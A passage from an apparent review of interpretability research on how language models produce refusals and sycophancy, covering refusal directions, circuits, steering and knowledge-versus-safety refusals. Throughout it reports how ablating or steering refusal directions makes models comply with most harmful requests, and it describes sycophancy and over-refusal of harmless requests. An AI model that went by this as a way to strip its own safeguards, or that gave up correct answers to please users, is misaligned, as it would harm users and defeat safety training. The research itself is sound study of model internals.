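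Other heads seem to support refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 22.9% of test requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with it off. When reasoning is off, the template still contains the start and end markers for reasoning, with nothing between them. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, attended strongly to this empty space when the model refused. Ablating these heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did. The probe was trained to distinguish refusals from other answers to harmful requests, so it was less likely to confuse refusal with harm.

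The two sets of heads come from different models and have opposite effects, so neither could be a complete refusal circuit. Many other components could also matter, despite these heads' influence. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so hundreds of components could each contribute a little to the signal along a refusal direction. Changing the signal along that direction would then affect refusal, even if ablating any one of those components did almost nothing.

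Researchers who have looked for a small set of components that produces refusal have had little success. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, could predict refusal from the activations of small open models but found no single component that controlled it cleanly. In an unpublished write-up, *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan found eight heads that accounted for most of the refusal signal in three pairs of prompts that differed by one word, but the heads didn't seem to control refusal in more varied prompts. Tan suspected that they were specific to the format of the original prompts.

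Looking for features doesn't narrow the set much. Prakash and colleagues used 861 harmful prompts and identified 2,538 sparse autoencoder features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and 110 in Llama 3.1 8B. These are totals over all the prompts, so a single refusal may involve far fewer. The difference between the models is also weak evidence of how localised refusal is in each, because the search covered many more candidate features in Gemma.

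About two thirds of the features in each model were inactive in normal runs on the prompts where they mattered. They seemed to become active only after the researchers suppressed features in earlier layers, a form of self-repair. A list of the features active during an ordinary refusal would therefore leave out many that can help produce one.

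## Can circuits for refusal and sycophancy be found and tested?

Changing the signal along the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses, but it could do so through components that play little part in ordinary refusals. To find which components are involved, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched for circuits on both sides of the direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They found fairly small circuits for refusal, but sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, was much harder to trace.

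### Splitting the computation at a direction

For a direction $v$ of length one, the strength of the signal at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is a single number,

$$z = v^\top h_{\ell,t}$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call this number the *coordinate*. A *reconstruction circuit* consists of edges before layer $\ell$ that bring the coordinate back to its normal value after the researchers disturb it. A *transmission circuit* consists of later edges that carry a change in the coordinate to the model's output.

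They ranked edges with EAP-IG and scored the circuits by faithfulness ($F$) and necessity ($N$). For refusal, they used the refusal direction at layer 15. The experiments involve several sets of edges, which are easy to confuse:

| Edges | How the researchers built the set | Purpose | $F$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 699 | Connected | Rebuild the refusal coordinate | 98.84% | 93.90% |
| 3,000 | Top-ranked | Test refusals and restore the coordinate | – | – |
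| 8,000 | Connected | Carry steering to the output | 87.05% | 99.69% |
| 10,699 | Two stages (699 + 10,000) | Link the prompt to the output | 85.61% | 99.65% |
| 10,699 | Direct, top-ranked | Link the prompt to the output | 71.10% | – |
| 21,605 | Direct, connected | Link the prompt to the output | 86.50% | 99.13% |

In a connected set, every edge lies on a complete path from the starting point to the target. A top-ranked set is just the highest-scoring edges, so its paths may have gaps.

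### Rebuilding the refusal signal

For the reconstruction circuit, the clean run was a normal run on a harmful prompt. In the corrupted run, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer. They then looked for edges that restore the layer-15 coordinate, summed over all the prompt's tokens. On 64 new prompts, 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges were enough to restore it.

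The circuit's 699 edges are only 0.27% of the total, but they could touch most of the 435 heads and MLPs before layer 15. The total is so high partly because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* counts components instead of edges. In four open models, 28–48% of the components before the steering point were needed to keep 88–101% of the effect of refusal steering.

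Restoring the coordinate doesn't guarantee the model will refuse, so the researchers also tested its answers using the separate set of 3,000 edges. The model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful requests normally and 6.3% with the direction removed. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 edges kept their normal signals, and 20.3% when only those edges lost them.

They then asked how much of the damage from ablating these edges came from the loss of the coordinate. They measured the log-odds that the model would begin its answer with a refusal:

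| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 4.943 |
| 3,000 edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Matched random edges ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| 3,000 edges ablated, layer-15 coordinate restored | 4.099 |

Restoring the coordinate recovered

$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = 94.2\%$$

of the loss, although the rest of the layer-15 state remained as the ablation had left it. So one number per token accounts for nearly all of the refusal signal that the ablation removed.

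This result is less surprising given how the researchers ablated the edges. They replaced the edges' signals with those from a run on the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed, so the two runs differed only in that direction and its effects on later components. Replacing the signals with those from a harmless prompt would be a harder test, because it could also change information about harm that lies along other directions.

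### Carrying a change to the output

*Steering* adds a vector to the residual stream, or subtracts one from it, while the model runs. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how steering affects a whole response and not just its first word. They generated answers with and without steering, then gave the model the same partial answer in both conditions and compared its most likely next token. Using the same partial answer avoids comparing unrelated words after the two answers diverge. Wherever the most likely tokens differed, they used EAP-IG to score the edges responsible, and they averaged the scores over the whole response.

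Circuits reached 85% faithfulness with about 10% of the edges from the steering layer onwards in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen3 8B. The remaining edges alone had almost no faithfulness. In the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues also compared steering vectors made by three different methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. A random circuit twice as large had a faithfulness below 10%.

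Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used the same kind of comparison to find transmission circuits for refusal and sycophancy. The refusal circuit had 8,000 edges and the sycophancy circuit had 2,998, each about 4% of the candidate edges. They then let the model write freely. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests it refused and its average sycophancy score, which another language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100.

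| Condition | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.44% | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 3.13% | 38.7 |
| Steering only through the circuit | 9.38% | 39.4 |
| Steering only through random edges | 98.44% | 79.7 |
| Steering with the circuit blocked | 98.44% | 80.0 |
| Steering with random edges blocked | 7.81% | 37.0 |

For both refusal and sycophancy, the circuit carries nearly all of the steering effect, and steering fails without it. The random edges have almost no effect, so these results are good evidence about how steering works in this model.

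### Why the steering circuit may not be the normal one

The circuit that transmits the effect of steering might not be the one the model uses without steering. Suppose an MLP promotes refusal only when the refusal coordinate exceeds 10, but the coordinate is between 4 and 6 on ordinary harmful prompts. Adding 8 would activate this MLP, so it would belong in the transmission circuit even though it plays no part in ordinary refusals. The search could also miss components that matter in ordinary refusals. If a head responds to a sign of harm that steering doesn't affect, it will behave the same way in both runs and get a score near zero.

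Cheng and colleagues' results for attention may be an example of this problem. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance on average when they fixed the attention weights at their unsteered values, but it lost 64% when they fixed the information that the heads copied. They conclude that steering changes what heads copy more than where they attend.

This may follow from adding the same vector $s$ at every token. If we ignore normalisation, the output of a head becomes

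$$\sum_j a_{i,j}(x_j+s)W_VW_O = \sum_j a_{i,j}x_jW_VW_O + sW_VW_O$$

because the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ add up to one. The head adds $sW_VW_O$ wherever it attends. In an ordinary refusal, the signal differs from token to token, so where a head attends could matter much more.

Limiting the strength of steering can make it more realistic. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that rescales the steering vector to match the size of a natural change in the activations, then compares its effect with the effect of inserting the model's own activations. Applying this test to refusal would show whether the same edges matter at strengths that normally occur in the model.

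In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for the circuit without steering, by swapping the outputs of single heads between prompts on sensitive topics and matched control prompts. In Qwen3 8B, head L17H17 was the strongest of ten candidates for starting a refusal. Ablating it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested, but swapping its output changed the main measure by only about 1%.

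Ablating single heads also had little effect on whole answers. In Phi-4-mini, people judged all 33 sampled answers to be refusals in normal runs, and 32 of 33 when Frank ablated the main trigger head. Ablating ten heads in different layers reduced the number of refusals to 8. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating a group of heads across layers left 29 of 30 refusals in place.

Frank studied Qwen3 8B, as did Cheng and colleagues, so one could check whether the later heads that Frank found, such as L22H7, also belong to the steering circuit. If they do, that would be better evidence that steering uses the model's normal route.

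### One circuit or two joined together?

Splitting the search at layer 15 might also help find a complete refusal circuit. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined the 699-edge reconstruction circuit to another 10,000 edges after layer 15, which they found with a new search rather than taking them from the steering circuit. The first part passed its whole layer-15 state to the second, not just the refusal coordinate. They compared the combined circuit with one found by searching directly from the prompt to the output, using the same corruption and the same measure of refusal.

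The model refused 98.44% of 64 harmful requests in normal runs and 31.25% with the refusal direction removed. It refused 90.63% when only the two-stage circuit kept its normal signals, and 51.56% when only the direct set of the same size did. The two-stage circuit therefore preserved 88.37% of the difference between normal runs and runs with the direction removed, and the direct set preserved 30.23%. These percentages aren't comparable with those for the 3,000-edge set, because in that experiment the model refused only 6.3% of requests with the direction removed.

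The direct search also found a connected circuit with similar faithfulness, but the first one had 21,605 edges, about twice as many. In a small test on 16 prompts, the refusal rate was 75% with this circuit, compared with 100% normally and 0% with the direction removed.

The two-stage method's advantage may be due to better ranking of the edges. The faithfulness of the direct set fell from 74.39% to 71.10% as it grew from 8,699 to 10,699 edges, which suggests that some of the added edges reduced faithfulness. Faithfulness scores can rank circuits in the wrong order, but here the model's written answers showed the same advantage. The result shows that the refusal direction is a useful place to divide the search, but it doesn't show that the model itself computes refusal in two stages.

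### Sycophancy is harder to rebuild

To study sycophancy, the researchers gave the model pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for non-sycophantic ones. They found one direction from the prompts, at layer 15, and another from the model's responses, at layer 20. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy scores between the two instructions. The response direction closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%.

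Rebuilding these coordinates took many more edges than it did for refusal. The connected circuit for the prompt direction needed 16,451 edges, or 6.30% of the candidates, to pass 85% faithfulness. For the response direction, the largest connected circuit tested had 14,656 edges and reached only 77.1% faithfulness.

Sets of just 3,000 top-ranked edges seemed to do much better, with faithfulness of 103.0% and 97.9%. But these sets didn't form complete paths from the input, and they included edges that lead straight into the target. Such edges can carry the finished signal without showing how the model produced it.

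The researchers also measured how much of the natural difference between the two instructions the response direction explains. They ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of its layer-20 state with values from the run with the other instruction. They then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one:

| Part of the state replaced | Share of the preference shift removed |
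|---|---|
| Response coordinate only | 29.73% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 48.51% |
| Complete state | 80.80% |

The response direction affects sycophancy, but it accounts for less than a third of the difference. This result isn't directly comparable with the 94.2% recovered for refusal, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that refusal is much closer to having a single direction. The refusal test started with damage produced by removing the direction, while this one started with a natural difference between instructions. A fairer comparison would replace the refusal coordinate in a run on a harmful prompt with its value from a matched harmless prompt.

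A search for circuits based on the natural difference shows why circuits should be tested for both faithfulness and necessity. Ablating a set of 9,776 edges lowered the sycophancy score from 81.95 to 20.35, but when only these edges kept their normal signals, the score was just 27.38. The ablation test alone would have made the set look like a complete sycophancy circuit. It took 99,979 edges to preserve most of the behaviour, with a score of 75.07 compared with 80.53 for the full model.

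### Different kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy may be harder to trace partly because it includes several behaviours. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied one of these, in which a model gives up a right answer because the user states a wrong one. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching showed that the user's opinion affects the last token's state from around layer 12, while the model starts retrieving its answer only at layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carry the opinion, and ablating them greatly reduced sycophancy with little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more attention heads carried the opinion.

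Eight of the ten most important heads were the same as in the original test when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, and also when the user stated it only after the model had answered. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four were the same. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pressure encoded the original right answer, which suggests that they help to suppress it. Chen and colleagues infer this role from probes, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the heads affect the answer.

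By contrast, Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads that seem to help a model resist false claims. In Gemma 2 2B, silencing heads that respond to false statements raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy hardly changed. When the model agreed with opinions that have no right answer, many of the same heads were active but wrote in a different direction. There may therefore be no single "sycophancy circuit", and the sycophancy that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu induced with instructions may differ from both agreement with false claims and agreement with opinions.

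### Changing the weights in a refusal circuit

If a circuit matters for refusal, training only its weights should change refusal precisely. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* for five categories of harm: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They followed each harmful request with the start of either a refusal or a helpful answer, and used EAP-IG to find the MLP output channels that best distinguished the two. Each channel corresponds to one column of an MLP's output matrix.

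They then fine-tuned two copies of the model, changing only the selected channels. One copy learned to refuse the harmful requests and the other learned to comply. The edited model has the weights

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^+$ is the refusing copy, $\theta^-$ is the complying copy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

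In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected channels were mostly in layers 1–6 and the final layer, 31. The top fifth of channels for any two categories had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.571 (range 0.540 to 0.609), compared with about 0.11 for two random sets of that size. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the categories share much of the same refusal mechanism.

The method may exaggerate how much the five categories share. The researchers drew the refusals and helpful openings from the same two lists for every category. Channels that distinguish "I can't" from "Sure" would therefore score highly in all five, even if the model detects each kind of harm separately. This could also help explain why the final layer is so prominent.

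Two controls test whether choosing these channels matters. One trains the MLP output weights without selecting a circuit, and the other trains the lowest-ranked channels. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused and, in parentheses, the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

| Category | Original model | No circuit selection | Lowest-ranked channels | Circuit |
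|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 (1.2) | 86.0 (15.4) | 65.0 (1.2) | 83.6 (2.6) |
| Hate | 61.8 (1.4) | 79.6 (0.8) | 74.6 (1.0) | 83.6 (1.0) |
| Health | 12.2 (1.2) | 49.2 (13.8) | 19.0 (0.8) | 51.4 (10.8) |
| Legal | 4.4 (1.2) | 46.8 (7.6) | 18.8 (1.6) | 42.6 (6.2) |
| Sexual | 8.4 (1.2) | 63.6 (3.8) | 46.2 (1.8) | 63.8 (7.2) |

Selecting a circuit cut refusals of harmless requests about crime from 15.4% to 2.6%, while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed similar. But across the other four categories, the average refusal rate for harmless requests was 6.3% with the circuit and 6.5% without it.

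In Llama, the circuit did better than the lowest-ranked channels by about 20 percentage points on harmful requests. In Gemma 3 4B, the average advantage was less than four points. There, the lowest-ranked channels produced more refusals in the health category, but they also produced many more refusals of harmless requests. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

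*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the previous study, suggests that the overlap between categories depends on how the channels are chosen. The researchers strengthened refusal by zeroing the rows of weights that most favoured compliance with harmful requests compared with similar harmless ones. In Qwen3 8B, the selected rows overlapped by 0.445 between hate and crime requests and by 0.287 between medical and legal requests, but by at most 0.13 between the two pairs. This method subtracts what harmful and harmless requests have in common and selects a smaller share of the weights, which may have revealed differences that the other method missed.

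Eswar and colleagues also found that two ways of ranking the rows shared only 3–6% of their top choices, yet both could strengthen refusal. Random rows in the same layers worked much less well, so the choice of rows mattered, but many different choices worked. As with facts, a successful edit doesn't show where the model normally produces refusals. The edits also made the model refuse more often on a harder set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, raising refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

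### How far do these results generalise?

The result that a small part of the model can carry refusal steering has the broadest support, because Cheng and colleagues found the same in three other models. The 699-edge reconstruction circuit, the restored coordinate and the comparison of two-stage and direct circuits all come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A different search might find other edges that work just as well.

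Another limitation is that some models may not have a single direction that controls refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests. Removing a direction averaged over the model's reasoning eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the answers incoherent. Dividing a circuit at either direction would be of little use in that model.

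Short answers are probably less of a problem for refusal, which usually begins in the first few words. They matter more for sycophancy, because a model might praise the user before correcting them. The main tests of sycophancy circuits stopped after 48 tokens, which is often only two or three sentences. The researchers also tested the smaller connected reconstruction circuits on 128-token answers to eight questions, and found that these circuits had only modest effects.

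## Do refusals from ignorance and refusals of harm share a mechanism?

Chat models also decline harmless questions when they can't answer them. If a user asks when an athlete was born, and the model has learned little about that athlete, it may reply that it doesn't have that information. To decline only the questions it can't answer, the model needs some internal signal of whether it can recall the answer. These *knowledge refusals* are often worded like *safety refusals*, so the same mechanism might produce both.

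### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in Gemma 2. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the base models to complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

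They then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse for features that detect unknown names. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, to find those that work for every type. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

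Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names, and also decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Changing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction made the model decline far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

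The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features affected refusals in the chat model. The base model therefore already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning seems to have connected this distinction to declining to answer. Fine-tuning seems to do something similar with harm, which base models can also detect before they learn to refuse.

The unknown-entity feature may also interfere with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, heads L18H5 and L20H3 help move facts about a name to the last token, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known.

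### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they interact. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of a sports figure with that name. In the attribution graph, "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features received input from others that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect.

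When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". On this account, the model refuses by default and answers when recognizing a name turns off that refusal.

The researchers tested this by changing the features in the model. When they activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the graph probably shows only part of the mechanism.

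This account could explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name but gave a famous paper by other people. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Yao and colleagues attribute falsehoods to mover heads that select the wrong information. Their account is compatible with this one because it concerns which answer the model gives, while this one concerns why the model answers instead of declining.

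A model that recognizes a name may still lack the fact needed to answer a question about it, so a signal of whether the answer is likely to be right would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model. Among questions the model had answered, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

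### Do models normally rely on these features?

Strong steering can change an answer through pathways that the model barely uses in ordinary runs. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether this was true of the entity features in Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the original effect. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the model's refusal rate on unknown-entity questions from 33% to 79%.

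They then set the feature to fixed values at the last token of the name. A value near the top of its normal range raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value beyond any seen in normal runs raised them by 12 points.

A further test paired 148 questions about known names with questions about unknown ones. The model declined the unknown-name questions about 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown-name question into its partner reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the same two steps reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

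The signal for familiarity may be spread over more than one feature. Che and Li repeated the test with a direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names:

| Model and direction | Difference reproduced in known-name questions | Difference removed from unknown-name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, putting the unknown-name value into a known-name question nearly reproduced the higher refusal rate, but the reverse swap made little difference. Other components may carry the same signal, or later ones may compensate for the change.

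These tests edited one token, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had changed weights that affect every token and layer. Che and Li found a similar gap for the safety refusal direction. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The audit is therefore good evidence that one feature's normal value at the name doesn't explain most knowledge refusals, but it doesn't rule out an important role for the same direction across the whole model.

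### Comparing the two kinds of refusal

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals are hard to compare because the prompts usually differ in topic and style. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, addressed this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one example, all four ask how to find a phone number, but for different people or organisations:

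| | Model should decline | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named resident of the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

The study tested six models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each trained for the study, first to decline unanswerable questions and then to decline unsafe ones. It kept a set of four prompts only if all six models declined the two they should decline and answered the other two.

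At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the answerable prompts from the average for the matching refused prompts. This gave one direction for knowledge refusals, $d^K$, and one for safety refusals, $d^S$. They measured how closely the two align by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^K \cdot d^S}{\|d^K\|\,\|d^S\|}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also trained probes to separate one kind of refusal from its matched answerable prompts, then tested them on the other kind. A probe that guesses would be right half the time.

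| Model | Highest alignment in any layer | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.794 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.962 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 0.750 | 0.962 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
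| Gemma 2 9B | 0.711 | 0.962 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

The directions aligned most closely between a quarter and halfway through the network. Probes trained on safety refusals worked about as well on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals did little better than chance on safety refusals. The same patterns appeared in the newer Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and again in Qwen3.5 9B on another set of 125 matched examples.

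Son and colleagues conclude that models first commit to refusing through a shared mechanism and then specify the reason. They also suggest that safety refusals depend more on this shared mechanism, which would explain the uneven transfer.

A difference in signal strength could produce the same uneven transfer. Suppose both kinds of refusal lie along one direction, where answerable prompts score 0, safety refusals score 4 and knowledge refusals score 10. A probe trained on safety refusals might set its threshold at 2, which would also separate every knowledge refusal from the answerable prompts. A probe trained on knowledge refusals might set its threshold at 5 and miss every safety refusal, so its accuracy would be 50%. Measuring transfer by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help distinguish these explanations.

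The refused prompts may also have more in common than being refused. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts ask about an individual and both answerable prompts ask about an organisation, so a direction that distinguishes people from organisations would appear in both comparisons. The refused prompts had less similar activations than the answerable ones, so shared wording alone doesn't explain the alignment, but shared differences in content still could.

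They also split each direction into a part common to both and a part specific to one kind of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for the specific part. These figures add no independent evidence, because they follow from the alignment: the length of the common part is

$$\cos\frac{\theta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part of length 0.71 by this method.

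### Where the reason for refusing appears

To find where the two kinds of refusal diverge, Son and colleagues took the part specific to knowledge refusals in the final layer and measured its strength in earlier layers. It was close to zero through most of the network, then became positive for knowledge refusals and negative for safety refusals in the last few layers.

The opposite signs in the final layer follow from how the researchers defined the direction. Earlier layers may represent the same distinction along other directions. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the measurement with directions from earlier layers, and the difference between the two kinds of refusal was still largest in the later layers.

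In the trained Llama model, the logit lens gives some idea of what the final-layer directions represent. The common direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separates knowledge-refusal words such as "presently" from safety-refusal words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

Adding either direction to the residual stream at the layer of highest alignment made the models decline more of the answerable prompts. The effect was strongest in the trained version of Llama and weakest in Gemma. In one example with a matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge-specific part led the model to give lack of information as its reason, while adding the safety-specific part led it to mention safety. The directions can therefore produce refusals, but the researchers didn't remove them from ordinary refusals, so the results don't show how much those refusals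 depend on them.

They also ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific direction. This weakened the signal along that direction more than ablating random heads did. Ablating the five heads that contributed most to the common direction had a similar effect on the common signal. Such results are likely whenever researchers choose heads because they write to a direction and then measure the signal along it. Also testing whether the models stopped refusing would have made the ablations more informative.

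### Why aligned directions don't establish a shared circuit

Two circuits can write to the same direction. One group of components might respond to an unfamiliar name and another to a harmful request, and both might add to a signal that later layers turn into "I'm sorry". The average directions for the two kinds of refusal would then align even though the model detected the two problems separately.

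Son and colleagues scored every head and found that most high-scoring heads seem to contribute to both kinds of refusal, while a smaller number contribute mainly to one. This is evidence that the two kinds share some components, but the scores don't show which connections matter, and the researchers don't present these heads as a complete circuit. A stronger test would search for the connections behind each kind of refusal and check whether each circuit also works for the other kind.

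Other studies find less alignment. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of prompts that differed only in a short phrase, such as a real or an invented name. In Qwen3 4B, the knowledge and safety directions had a cosine of 0.19 at the layers where each had the most effect. These layers were different, which may partly explain the low figure. The knowledge prompts were also factual questions, while the safety prompts were instructions, so they shared less wording than the prompts in the study by Son and colleagues.

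Despite the low alignment, changing the direction for one kind of refusal could affect the other kind. When Itai and colleagues weakened the safety direction, the model invented an actress for a film role it had previously not recognised. They also found that weakening the direction for ambiguous questions reduced knowledge refusals but hardly affected safety refusals.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found cosines of 0.25 to 0.68 in three newer models. They built a general direction for declining unanswerable questions by combining directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises. They steered the models on an ordinary question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Steering Gemma 3 with the general direction made it call this a trick question,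 while steering it with the safety direction made it decline on the grounds that the answer would be sexually suggestive.

Across the models, 87–96% of valid replies under the general direction gave reasons such as uncertainty or a false premise, while 96–100% of those under the safety direction mentioned safety. However, changing the general direction also affected safety refusals, and in one model this effect hardly changed when the researchers removed the general direction's overlap with the safety direction. Cosine similarity between two refusal directions is therefore a poor guide to how independent the two kinds of refusal are.

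There may also be more than two kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions and found that the most common type of refusal wording depended on which direction was used for steering.

### Withholding an answer the model knows

In most knowledge refusals, the model probably has no right answer to withhold. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite case, in which the model knows the answer but may be told not to give it. Llama 2 chat models were instructed to answer truthfully in one word without using a particular word. For the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word was either "California" or a wrong answer such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

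To find the components responsible, they treated the final vector as a sum of 1,057 contributions in the 7-billion-parameter model: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. They scored contribution $i$ by

$$\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i' + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)$$

where $r_j$ is a contribution when a wrong answer is forbidden, $r_i'$ is the same component's contribution when the right answer is forbidden, and $\mathrm{LO}$ is the log-odds of the right answer. A large negative score means that the component helps to suppress the answer.

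Replacing the 35 most suppressive contributions, from 28 heads and 7 MLPs, lowered the right answer's odds as much as replacing all 1,057. The 13-billion-parameter model needed 36 replacements, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed 34. These counts leave out earlier components that affect the answer only by changing what the counted ones suppress. Some of the remaining components also counteract suppression, so the 35 can match the overall effect even though other components influence the answer.

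The wrong answers suggest that recall still takes place. If the model would normally rank "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" in that order, forbidding "Football" typically makes it answer "Tennis". The suppressing components lower the rank of the right answer and its close variants, which leaves the next candidate on top. If the instruction prevented recall altogether, we would have less reason to expect that candidate so reliably.

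But recall and suppression are not fully independent. The most suppressive heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the right answer, so they seem to use information about what the model is about to output. They could also suppress a word that wasn't forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model normally gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues described the assistant as being "from California", that fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. The heads worked in varied ways, and the researchers could not fully explain what determined where even one of them attended.

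*MoRFI* (2026) also separates what a model has stored from what it outputs. It found that steering single sparse autoencoder features in fine-tuned models could recover facts that the models had stopped giving. A comparison model had stored 72–87% of the recovered facts.

A model can fail to answer for at least three reasons: it never stored the fact, it failed to extract it, or it extracted it and then suppressed it. The steered refusal about LeBron James could help distinguish the last two. If "Akron" still reached the last token, the unknown-entity feature would be suppressing an answer the model had recalled. If "Akron" remained only at the position of the name, the feature would be blocking extraction, as its effect on attention suggests.
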